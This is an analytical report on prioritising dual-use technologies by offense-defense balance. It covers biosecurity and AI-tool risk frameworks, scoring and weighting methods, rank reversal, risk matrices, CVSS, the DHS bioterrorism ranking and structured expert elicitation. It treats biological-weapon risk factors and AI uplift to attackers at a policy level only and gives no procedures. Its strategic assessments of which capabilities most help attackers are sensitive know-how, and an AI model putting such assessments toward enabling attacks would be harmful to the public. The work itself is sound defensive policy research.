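The committee assessed twelve capabilities qualitatively, then ranked them by level of concern. Re-creating known viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous and using microbes to produce harmful chemicals inside the body ranked highest. Human gene drives, which would spread a harmful trait through a population by inheritance, ranked lowest because an attacker would have to wait generations for the trait to spread.

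The same capability often raises high concern on some factors and lower concern on others. *NASEM Report* (2018), from the biodefense newsletter Pandora Report, describes one that depends on microbes living in the human body. The committee's concern was lower on two factors because introduced microbes rarely persist and the work takes great expertise. But its concern was medium-high about the technology's usability and high about the difficulty of mitigation. The committee combined these ratings by judgment. A numerical scheme would need weights, and the choice of weights can change the ranking.

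Ratings also go out of date at different speeds. In *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger (2024) reassessed the microbiome, the community of microbes in the body. Within a few years of the 2018 report, researchers had overcome several of the obstacles it listed, and American regulators had approved two microbiome treatments. But most treatments last two weeks at best and need high, regular doses, so the obstacles to a weapon could remain. A funder who updated only the first of the four factors would overestimate how much the danger had grown. DiEuliis and colleagues think the framework probably still works for conventional biological agents, but they are less confident about technologies that do economic damage or don't involve such agents.

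### Scores for AI tools

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, cover AI systems in general. They list six elements and divide each into two dimensions, for twelve in all:

| Element | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Raw capability | Breadth, depth |
| Accessibility and control | Level of access, complexity of interaction |
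| Adaptability | Ease of modification, ease of transferring knowledge to other models |
| Release | Control over distribution, reach into other products |
| Safeguards | Technical limits, monitoring and auditing |
| Context | Geopolitical stability, strength of regulation |

Corsi and colleagues give no scale for rating the dimensions and leave measurement to future work. Even with a scale, a high rating would show that a technology matters a great deal but not whom it helps, because many of the dimensions can favor either attackers or defenders. For example, an AI model that is easy to modify is easier to turn into either a detector or a producer of fake news. Their worked example, on AI and disinformation, covers the attackers' side much more fully, and describes improved detection tools for defenders in only three of the twelve rows.

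RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, went further with their Global Risk Index, published in 2025. It covers AI tools built for biology, such as programs that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The team defined eight categories, found 1,131 tools and chose 57 of the most advanced. They rated each tool on its capabilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

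RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools Red (high concern), 15 Amber (follow up case by case), and the other 29 as needing no immediate action. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the Red tools are open source. Restricting the open-source ones now would do little good, because anybody can keep a copy.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the published index does not name the 57 tools, presumably because a public list of the most dangerous ones would help people who want to misuse them. But without the names, outside experts cannot rate the same tools and see how many of the thirteen they would rate Red.

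A composite score can also give the same total to tools that pose different risks. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some biological tools could make deadlier attacks possible without lowering the skill an attacker needs. Such tools are mostly relevant to states and advanced laboratories, and they call for different defenses from tools that let many more people do something already possible.

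RAND is now turning the index into an observatory that will keep the ratings current. It plans to have a language model sort descriptions of new tools and pass the worrying ones to experts. Zakaria presented the project in January 2026, including a calculator for developers. A developer will enter a model's characteristics and the planned form of release, and get a risk estimate with pointers to safeguards. This is an advance for judging technologies before deployment, because a developer could compare an open release with a restricted one while both are still possible. However, the information will come from people who want to release their tool, and RAND says the result is not a safety certificate.

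### Scores for a whole domain

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), a RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, assesses biology as a whole, without rating particular technologies. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarizes the five asymmetries it identifies, four of which favor the attacker:

- *Speed.* Pathogens multiply by themselves, while people have to develop, test, make and distribute vaccines.
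- *Cost.* Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and protecting everyone against it costs billions.
- *Threat surface.* An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and defenders must prepare for all of them.
- *Tolerance for failure.* Attackers can fail and try again, while one failure by the defenders could be catastrophic.
- *Access to tools and knowledge.* Defenders have more money and can work in the open. This is their one advantage, and cheaper biotechnology may erode it.

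The four-to-one count doesn't show how far the balance leans, because one asymmetry could outweigh the other four. The list is more useful to a funder as a set of gaps to close. A vaccine for one disease barely reduces the threat surface, but clean indoor air reduces it a lot because filters work against many pathogens that no one has identified yet. Turner therefore recommends defenses that don't depend on knowing the pathogen.

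### From danger to benefit

Nearly all these schemes measure only danger. The two experts who presented the National Academies' work to the press and public said benefits were outside its scope, according to Pandora Report. Tucker's contributors each wrote a section on their technology's uses, as Sprinkle notes, but they did not score utility. DiEuliis and colleagues say discussion of these technologies has been overwhelmingly about risks, and they want future evaluations to cover benefits too.

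A funder cannot identify the technologies that most help defenders by reversing a danger ranking. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, largely sets aside defensive and analytic tools, including those for harmless classification and quality control. That is reasonable in a brief about risk. But a program that traces pathogens and a program that does nothing both rank near the bottom for danger, so reversing the ranking would put both near the top.

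A benefit score also has to include the harm that a technology prevents, including by deterrence. The evaluator has to ask whether defenders will use the technology and whether it would have arrived anyway. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher who co-wrote the Global Risk Index, raises the question of use in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. He is tired of papers announcing that a new AI tool will speed up vaccine development. He asks whether anyone has checked that vaccine developers need the tool, that it works better than what they already have, and that they can install it in less than a month.

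Moulange proposes measuring defenders' uplift, the improvement in their performance that comes from access to a technology. Researchers already run randomized trials to see how much a language model helps students with laboratory biology. Moulange would like trials that give a new tool to some expert defenders and withhold it from others. These trials would provide much better evidence than a rating of high, medium or low, but they require at least a prototype.

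The questions in the schemes mostly fall under five criteria. Accessibility has the most questions, including IARPA's on the time needed to develop a weapon, Tucker's on ease of misuse, the National Academies' on what attackers would need, and the index's on availability. Severity covers the size of the harm and most ratings of capability. Countermeasures cover IARPA's question about building defenses first, the National Academies' questions about the potential for mitigation, and Corsi and colleagues' questions about safeguards.

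Speed of spread needs a clear definition. In RAND's asymmetries, it means how fast a pathogen spreads. Tucker's team also rated how far a technology had already spread between countries, but that belongs under accessibility. Asymmetry gets the least attention, although it is the comparison closest to what a ranking of defenses needs. Only the RAND report and IARPA's question about regret compare the two sides at all directly.

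The merged checklist pairs each question about danger with one about defense:

| Criterion | Question about attackers | Question about defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Which attackers could obtain and use it, and how soon? | Which defenders could, and would they have it first? |
| Asymmetry | Does it speed up the step that holds attackers back? | Does it speed up the step that holds defenders back? |
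| Severity | Could it make a successful attack worse? | Could it limit the loss? |
| Speed of spread | Could it help the harm spread before anyone responds? | Could it make the response faster? |
| Countermeasures | Could it defeat existing defenses? | Does it add a defense that people will use? |

### Four candidates and two raters

A rater can answer each pair with one number, from −2 if the technology clearly helps attackers more to +2 if it clearly helps defenders more. The ratings below illustrate how two careful people could score the four running examples. Each cell lists Rater A's number, then Rater B's.

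| Criterion | AI flaw finder | Translation into memory-safe code | Microbial forensics | AI protein design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | −1 / +1 | +1 / +1 | 0 / +1 | −1 / 0 |
| Asymmetry | −1 / +1 | +2 / +2 | +1 / +2 | −1 / 0 |
| Severity | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −2 / −1 |
| Speed of spread | −1 / +1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / +1 | 0 / +1 |
| Countermeasures | +1 / +1 | +1 / +2 | +1 / +1 | 0 / +2 |

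The raters differ in 13 of the 20 cells. The most serious differences are the three where they give opposite signs, all for the flaw finder. Rater A assumes that everybody gets the tool on the same day and that small organizations install patches late. Rater B assumes that maintainers of important software get it some months before everyone else and that users install patches promptly. The raters may agree completely about the software but be scoring two different ways of releasing it. Splitting the entry into "flaw finder, open release" and "flaw finder, maintainers first" would remove most of the disagreement.

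Code translation is much easier to score. Attackers gain little from it, and both raters give it no negative marks, so its total cannot be negative with any positive weights on the criteria. Rater A gives it slightly less credit as a countermeasure because an automatic translator can introduce new mistakes and because many attacks do not depend on memory errors.

For protein design, both raters accept that the technology could make some attacks worse. They disagree about whether it would help with vaccines, because Rater B expects better designs to become countermeasures, while Rater A expects most of them to be delayed by testing and manufacturing. More information about how vaccine makers spend their time could settle that. The disagreement about forensics is harder to settle because it partly concerns how governments would behave after an accusation.

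IARPA's question about regret is a quick way to check the table. Few people would regret translating old code if a rival stole the translator. The theft of a forensic method would probably cause some regret. For protein design and the flaw finder, the answer depends on exactly what the thief got and what defenders had done by then. This one question separates the easy case from the hard ones about as well as twenty ratings do, but it doesn't measure how much good each technology would do.

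The checklist also leaves out what would happen without funding. Companies have commercial reasons to build flaw finders and protein-design tools, so a grant may speed these up very little. Moulange observes that much defensive work has no customers whose payments would show what it is worth. This is probably truer of forensics than of drug design, so forensics could belong higher on a funder's list than its ratings suggest.

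### Does a neutral tool stay neutral?

Moulange classifies protein design as neutral because scientists can design proteins that block a disease about as easily as proteins that make one worse. But he thinks a neutral tool is not good enough in biology, because RAND's asymmetries give attackers the advantage once both sides have it. For example, an improved pathogen spreads by itself, unlike an improved vaccine. He therefore warns against developing neutral capabilities without safeguards in a domain that already favors attack.

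For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that a vaccine takes one month to design and eleven months to test and produce, while a hostile laboratory spends ten months on design and two on everything else. A tool that halves design time for both cuts the defenders' total from 12 months to 11.5, or about 4%, and the attackers' total from 12 months to 7, or about 42%. The tool speeds up design equally for both sides, but it helps the attackers far more because design takes up most of their time.

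The result can reverse with different attackers. A group that can design quickly but needs eleven months to learn the laboratory work also saves only 4%. Many of Tucker's contributors stressed tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and cannot get from instructions. Sprinkle concluded from their chapters that these technologies would be far beyond even an ambitious terrorist group without help from a state or company, though an advanced state might succeed over time. By that account, better design tools would help hostile states much more than they help amateurs.

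That judgment is from 2013, and general-purpose AI may be weakening it. Moulange cites OpenAI's warning in June 2025 that its coming models would probably give novices meaningful help with biological weapons if someone broke the safeguards. Zakaria argues that the risk from a biological tool changes when people connect it to an AI system that can plan and reason. A design tool that is little help to a novice by itself could be more useful alongside an AI system that gives advice on laboratory work.

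"Neutral" could also mean that a tool cuts both sides' costs by the same proportion. Suppose an attack costs $1 million and the defense against it costs $1 billion. If the tool halves both, the ratio is still one to a thousand. More people may then be able to afford the attack, which would increase harm. But defenders save $500 million, and if they were short of money, they could now afford protection they previously went without. The attacker's existing advantage in biology is the same whichever effect is larger, so it cannot determine which one is. Similarly, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, equal growth in both sides' effort can favor either side, depending on the starting level.

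Moulange is therefore right that a funder should not count a neutral tool as a defense, and that such a tool can make an unfavorable domain worse. But his argument does not establish that it will. To show that it will, an evaluator has to know which step holds each side back. A whole field is also too varied for one label. The Global Risk Index, which he helped write, put 29 of its 57 tools in the group that needed no immediate action and 13 in the group of highest concern. A ranking should list a program that designs vaccine components for a few trusted laboratories separately from an open model that will design almost anything.

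### Does forensics help only defenders?

Moulange considers microbial forensics clearly defensive. He wants investigators to be able to tell whether someone engineered a pathogen, trace it to a region or even a laboratory, and prove this to a court's standard, which would strengthen deterrence. He adds that this gives attackers no advantage.

Deterrence is a good but limited argument for forensics. If half of all expected harm comes from attackers who fear punishment, and forensics prevents a fifth of their attempts, total expected harm falls by 10%. That would be an enormous benefit for a pandemic. But forensics doesn't deter people who expect to die in the attack or intend to claim responsibility. Once a disease is spreading, it also limits the damage only indirectly, for example by giving doctors early warning that they may be facing something unusual.

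"No advantage" is slightly too strong, because attackers could also use some defensive tools. *Cyber Defense Effectiveness Evaluation for ICS Under Uncertainty* presents a model for judging how well defenses would protect industrial control systems, and acknowledges that an attacker could swap the inputs and use it to plan an attack. Similarly, in biology, a hostile laboratory could use a copy of a forensic program to learn how recognizable its own work is. Restricting access to the program would reduce this danger but make the findings harder for other countries to check, and a suspected government is unlikely to accept a verdict from a secret program run by its rival.

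A confident mistake could do more damage than a leak, because blaming the wrong country for an epidemic might lead to sanctions or a war. IARPA's question about misreading also applies, since building a good reference library means collecting samples of dangerous microbes, which another country's spies could mistake for weapons research. These risks don't make forensics an offensive technology, and it probably still belongs above protein design on a list of defenses, provided that the entry describes laboratories with known error rates whose findings rival governments have some reason to believe.

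## How much do the weights and scoring rules decide the order?

The two raters in the last section gave each technology five ratings, and a funder still has to turn these into one order. The usual tool is a weighted sum. The evaluator:

1. measures every option on every criterion, in natural units such as dollars or months
2. converts the measurements to a common scale such as 0 to 1, which analysts call normalization
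3. gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 1
4. multiplies each converted score by its weight and adds up the results.

Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, write the value of an option as

V = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ(xᵢ)

where x is the measurement on criterion i, v is the converted score and w is the weight. A common conversion is min-max normalization. The worst option on the list gets 0, the best gets 1, and the rest fall in between in proportion. For a criterion where more is better, v = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

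### What a weight means

*Common mistakes in making value trade-offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much an option must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. The trade-off that a weight sets depends on the range of values the options take on each objective. Suppose the options on a list avert between $0 and $10 million of harm a year, and an attacker would need between 0 and 8 months to repurpose them. With equal weights, $10 million counts for as much as eight months, so a month is worth $1.25 million. If the range were 0 to 16 months instead, equal weights would make a month worth half as much.

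Many evaluators ignore the ranges and ask how important each criterion is. Parnell and Trainor consider this question poorly defined, but their students say they understand the problem and then go back to judging importance.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows how min-max normalization can distort a ranking. In its example, a car buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. The Accord is best on everything except price, where the Cavalier is best, and the Cavalier is worst or tied for worst on everything else. Min-max normalization gives the Cavalier the full score for price and the Accord zero, although their prices differ by only $200. As a result, the Cavalier scores 7 out of 10 overall and the Accord only 3.

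In swing weighting, the evaluator considers the ranges directly. They imagine an option that is worst on every criterion and choose the one criterion they would most like to raise from worst to best. They give that swing 100 points and score the other swings in proportion. A car buyer would probably give few points to saving $200. If the buyer fully corrects the weights for the ranges, price gets about 18% of the weight and the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

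People seldom correct their weights enough. Monat reviews experiments that measured this with an index, where 1 means full correction and 0 means none. Two studies found averages of 0.34, and another found 0.12 when people judged importance directly and 0.62 when they used swing weighting. The Cavalier still wins at 0.62, by about 5.1 to 4.9. Monat chose an example in which one heavily weighted criterion hardly varies, and he accepts that poor correction often leaves the decision unchanged. Still, a list of grant proposals with nearly equal budgets and a heavy weight on cost would have the same problem.

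Parnell and Trainor also describe how a group can agree on swing weights. Each person spreads 100 points over the criteria, and those with unusual answers explain them. The group votes again until it agrees on the order of the weights, then averages the numbers. The analysts record any remaining disagreement and test whether it would change the choice. Parnell and Trainor report that it often doesn't.

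### How a losing project can pick the winner

Suppose a funder compares three projects on how much harm each would prevent per year and how many months an attacker would need to repurpose it. The two criteria have equal weight, and more months are better. The funder then receives a fourth proposal, D.

| Project | Harm averted ($ million) | Months to repurpose | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
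| A | 10 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 16 | – | 0.50 |

B ranks above A, by 0.80 to 0.75, before D is added to the list. After D is added, A ranks above B, by 0.625 to 0.55, and D ranks third. The order of A and B changes even though nothing about either of them has changed. This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of two options caused by adding or removing a third, or by changing the scoring rule.

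Adding D reverses the order of A and B because it changes how many dollars a month is worth. A averts $4 million more than B, but B takes four months longer to repurpose, so B should rank higher only if a month is worth more than $1 million. Without D, the equal weights value a month at $1.25 million, which puts B ahead. D doubles the range of months, which halves the value of a month to $625,000 and puts A ahead.

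A careful evaluator would notice this and give months twice the weight of harm, because the swing is now twice as large. B then leads A again, by 0.53 to 0.50, but D comes first with 0.67, although it averts no harm. In a weighted sum, D earns points for being hard to misuse, as if that were valuable in itself. In the harm formula from earlier in the report, difficulty of misuse only reduces the harm that a technology adds, so a harmless project that protects nobody scores zero. A funder who uses a weighted sum should at least require a minimum amount of averted harm.

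In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a popular method devised by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, users compare options two at a time, and their answers are turned into scores that add up to 1 on each criterion. According to *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004), Belton and Gear found in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (1983) that adding or deleting a copy of one option can reverse the order of others. Two later researchers also got rank reversals by removing a criterion on which all the options were equal.

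In an invented example, project X has raw scores of 1 and 8 on two equally weighted criteria, Y has 8 and 2, and Z has 1 and 2. Dividing each score by its criterion's total (10 and 12) and averaging the results puts Y ahead of X by 0.48 to 0.38. Then a second university submits an identical copy of Y. The totals rise to 18 and 14, and X now leads both copies by 0.31 to 0.29. The order changes because the copy adds most of its points to the criterion where Y is strong, which reduces Y's share of that total.

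*The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) traces the dispute over rank reversal to papers that Belton and Gear exchanged with Saaty and Vargas between 1983 and 1985. Saaty's side replied that a reversal can be legitimate, because an option's worth may depend on what else is available. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* calls reversal undesirable but argues that it doesn't by itself invalidate the method, and that users need to work out which situations the method suits.

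Overlap between projects matters when the funder can pay for several. A second tool that finds the same software flaws as the first is worth little once the first exists, which is a reason to lower the second tool's score after funding the first. Overlap gives no reason to prefer one project to another when there is money for only one.

Fixed scales prevent these reversals. The funder sets the ends of each scale before reading any proposals, say $0 to $20 million and 0 to 24 months, and chooses swing weights for those ranges. Adding a proposal then doesn't change the other proposals' scores. Monat recommends scales of this kind, with ends taken from the decision-maker's experience, and thinks ordinary importance weights are good enough for them. This seems too lenient, because the weights still have to match the chosen ends.

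*An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices* (Barzilai and Golany) avoids reversals by multiplying instead of adding. With equal weights, A scores √(10 × 4), or 6.3, and B scores √(6 × 8), or 6.9. D has no effect on either number and scores zero, which is sensible here. However, the method makes the strong assumption that doubling the months is always worth as much as doubling the harm averted.

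### Adding and multiplying labels

Most schemes in use rely only on ratings, not on estimates in dollars or months. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) compares American and Chinese technology by rating each country from 1 to 5 on many measures. Its analysts give each measure a high, medium or low weight and add up the results within five categories. They don't give an overall score, because that would require assumptions about how much each category matters.

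Numbers like these are ordinal, meaning they record the order of the levels but not the distance between them. Suppose a rating of 1 means that a technology averts $100,000 of harm, and each further step means ten times as much. Going from 1 to 2 adds $900,000 and going from 4 to 5 adds $900 million, but either step adds one point to the total. The choice of numbers can also decide which project ranks higher. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, a project with one high and one low ties with a project with two mediums. If they count as 1, 2 and 5, the first project wins, and if they count as 1, 4 and 5, the second does.

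Multiplying is right when the factors actually combine that way and each has a true zero. The number of attacks, the chance of success and the loss per success meet both conditions, since harm is zero if nobody attacks, however large the loss would have been. Silberglitt, Cook and colleagues, in *Systematic Method for Prioritizing Investments in Game-Changing Technologies*, multiply experts' confidence that a technology will overcome its technical problems by their confidence that it will overcome its implementation problems. If these are 80% and 50%, the product is 40%, while the average is 65%. The product is correct provided that the 50% already assumes technical success. Silberglitt and colleagues then plot benefit, feasibility and cost together without combining them into a total.

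Multiplying ordinal labels is no better than adding them. But if every step on every scale means a tenfold increase, the labels behave like logarithms, and adding them ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the underlying quantities. The evaluator has to define the levels that way from the start.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that organizations use them for everything from highway construction to terrorism, although little research shows that they improve decisions. He also shows that a matrix can order risks worse than random choice would if likely events tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proofs, describes this result as seriously counterintuitive.

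For example, a risk matrix might rate a likelihood as high if it is above 50% and a loss as high if it is above $50 million. One high and one low rating make a medium risk, and two low ratings make a low risk. Event X, with a 65% chance of costing $10 million, is then a medium risk, and event Y, with a 40% chance of costing $35 million, is a low one. But the expected loss is $6.5 million from X and $14 million from Y. If every event's likelihood in percent and loss in millions of dollars add up to 75, as they do for X and Y, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so the matrix is worse than a coin toss at ranking medium risks against low ones.

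Threats to society follow this pattern at least roughly, since ransomware is common and engineered pandemics are not. But Cox showed only what can happen, and a less extreme pattern distorts the ranking less. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu examined his concern using data on infections from tainted blood. They accept that a matrix can help people discuss risks and tell high ones from low ones. A funder could reasonably use a matrix to discard weak proposals, but not to choose among the good ones.

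### A strange formula that mostly works

Companies worldwide use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) studied version 3, released in 2015. An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network (a value of 0.85) or must touch the machine (0.2). These values go into an equation that includes a term raised to the 15th power. The official specification doesn't explain the power, the constants or the values for the answers.

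The equation looks strange because mathematicians fitted it to experts' opinions. CVSS-SIG, the group of experts that maintains CVSS, sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity and hired a team to find an equation that would reproduce the levels. The team could not match them exactly, so the specification allows an error of half a point. There are 2,592 possible combinations of answers and only 101 possible scores, so many different flaws must share a score. This problem was worse in an earlier version, where CVSS-SIG reported that scores bunched together in a few places.

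Mell and colleagues tested whether the equation at least reflects what the maintainers think. They had twelve maintainers compare, in pairs, 66 types of flaw that cover 90% of those in the American national database. They merged the answers by a voting procedure, then looked for the set of scores closest to the official ones that agreed with the merged answers. The official scores differed from this set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Mell and colleagues conclude that people can use the equation without understanding how it works.

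This is a good result for CVSS, and the test would be easy to repeat. A funder could ask its experts to compare pairs of projects and check whether the scoring rule gives the same answers. But the test compares a formula with the opinions of the people it came from, so it can't show whether attackers use the high-scoring flaws. Tests of EPSS, a newer ranking of flaws, try to show this. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that simple linear scores can beat intuition when people check the predictions against reality, and that users of scoring methods often skip this check.

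### Ranking 28 biological agents

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents by the expected deaths from attacks using them. It split an attack into 17 stages, from how often a terrorist group attempts one to whether anyone detects it, and asked experts for the probability of each outcome at each stage. It then multiplied the probabilities along every path by the likely deaths. Unlike a scheme that multiplies labels, this method multiplied real quantities, but the experts had to guess thousands of them.

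The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) severely criticized the result for mathematical mistakes and for models far more detailed than the data could support. One formula was meant to give the expected number of attacks before the authorities stop a group. If each further attack has a 90% chance of evading them, the correct answer is 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10. The department's formula gave 1.25, and its proposed correction gave 91.

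The dispute about normalization matters most for ranking defenses. DHS divided each agent's risk by the total, so that the 28 risks added up to 1. The National Academies' chapter on the method, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, describes a hypothetical case in which cheap detectors and fast quarantine cut the harm from every agent by two-thirds. This improvement "would not change a single normalized result", because each risk and the total would fall by the same proportion. A funder who judged defenses by these numbers would give no credit to those that work equally well against every agent.

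DHS (2008) replied that its leaders had asked for relative risks, and that removing the normalization was a "push of a button" change to how it presented the results. Relative risks are enough if the only purpose is to compare agents. DHS conceded one mistake, which it said had not affected the results. It also pointed to a much simpler multi-criteria analysis, run in parallel, that confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This is some evidence that the order did not depend entirely on the method. However, the same department did both analyses, and they could agree because they share a wrong assumption.

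The reviewers also noted that three of the 28 agents together accounted for 80% of the estimated probability of being chosen by attackers. They wanted this shown next to the results so that readers could see how much the ranking depended on guesses about attackers' preferences. They also doubted that a strict ranking was the best format, because one cheap measure might work against several agents that are each outside the top group, and readers couldn't see that from a ranked list of agents.

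### Finding out whether an order is stable

The ratings of the four running examples show how an evaluator can test an order. With equal weights, Rater A's totals are 4 for translating old code, 1 for microbial forensics, −2 for the flaw finder and −4 for protein design. Rater B's totals for the same technologies are 5, 5, 4 and 2. Both raters produce the same order, except that Rater B's totals tie the first two.

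The evaluator should first check for dominance. One technology dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In Rater A's ratings, code translation dominates the other three technologies, so it comes first under any positive weights and any numbering of the labels that keeps their order. Forensics also dominates protein design. In Rater B's ratings, forensics dominates the flaw finder, but no technology dominates all the others.

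When dominance doesn't settle the order, the evaluator can have a computer draw thousands of sets of weights at random and count how often each option comes first. In an example this small, the evaluator can calculate the shares exactly. If all sets of weights are equally likely, Rater B's scores put code translation first 49% of the time, forensics 49% and protein design 2%. The order of the top two depends only on whether countermeasures get more weight than speed of spread. If the funder decides that they do, code translation comes first 98% of the time, so nobody has to settle the exact weights.

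Testing with random weights shows only how much the order depends on the weights. It would not reveal that the raters' totals for the flaw finder differ by six points because they assumed different ways of releasing it. The evaluator should repeat the test with each rater's numbers rather than their average.

A funder can also publish tiers instead of exact ranks. *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002) describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sorted diseases into tiers. CDC staff rated each disease from 0 to +++ on illness, death, ease of spread, public fear and the need for special preparation. They then published categories A, B and C, with C for possible future threats. Rotz and colleagues say the categories "should not be considered definitive". Tiers avoid false precision. The CDC, for example, did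 not have to defend ranking anthrax one place above plague.

The weights still matter at the boundary between tiers. CDC staff made an overall judgment rather than adding up the ratings, but counting the plus signs gives the same A and B groups. Diseases in category A have between 10 and 14, and those in category B have at most 9. Tularemia is in A with 10, and glanders is in B with 9. Without the ratings for public fear, tularemia, glanders and the viral hemorrhagic fevers (also in A) would all have 9. A funder who publishes tiers should therefore name the projects closest to each boundary and state which change in the weights would move them across it.

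## How well can experts judge which side a technology will help?

Raters A and B's totals for the flaw finder differed by six points, and changing the weights cannot resolve a disagreement about the ratings themselves. A funder could add more experts to the discussion, but the most senior or confident would probably do most of the talking, and the others might change their ratings to match. To prevent this, organizers use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgments.

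### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe a typical study:

1. A facilitator sends the experts a briefing on the problem, the evidence and the exact quantities to estimate.
2. Each expert writes down estimates and reasons without seeing anyone else's.
3. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons behind the outlying answers.
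4. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle or reach a planned limit.

Three rounds usually take three to four months. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but answers that converge are not necessarily more accurate. Some people move toward the group's middle answer just because it is the middle.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version of the Delphi method that does not aim for consensus. Experts study the question and make private estimates, discuss them as a group with a moderator, and then make final private estimates, which the organizers average. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning.

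For each estimate, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. The organizers then stretch or shrink the ranges to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is that 30% of attacks will succeed, and they are 60% sure the true figure is between 20% and 40%. To get a 90% range, the organizers multiply the distance from the best guess to each bound by 90/60, which gives 15% to 45%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that such a range reflects the expert's uncertainty, not the natural variation in the outcome. For example, an expert could be certain that 30% of attacks succeed without knowing whether the next one will.

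### Testing the experts first

A plain average gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, proposed a remedy called the classical model. Each expert first answers perhaps ten or twenty test questions from the same field, to which the organizers know the answers and the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the intervals should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

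The calibration score compares these expected shares, p, with the shares of true answers that actually fell in each interval, s:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

N is the number of test questions, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard way to measure how large a mismatch chance alone produces. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

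An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke's model also rewards narrow ranges with an information score. This score is the average over all questions of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability assigned to interval i and rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that the interval covers. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and experts below a calibration cutoff get no weight.

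In an invented example, three experts answer 20 test questions. They then forecast by how many percentage points an openly released tool for finding security flaws will raise the share of cyberattacks that succeed.

| Expert | True answers per interval (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | Calibration | Information | Weight | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 61% | −2 |
| Ben | 3, 8, 7, 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 39% | +1 |
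| Carla | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0% | +10 |

With equal weights, the average forecast is +3, so the tool appears to help attackers. With performance weights, the average is −0.8, so the tool appears to help defenders slightly. Carla gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them.

Performance weights will look good on the questions used to set them. To avoid this problem, Abigail Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) set the weights on 80% of each study's test questions and scored the result on the other 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 26 less than one time in a thousand.

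This is fairly strong evidence, though one of the two researchers invented the method. An earlier check by Robert Clemen found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. The advantage also came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, performance weights were somewhat less well calibrated than equal weights, so a funder who mainly fears false confidence might reasonably prefer a plain average.

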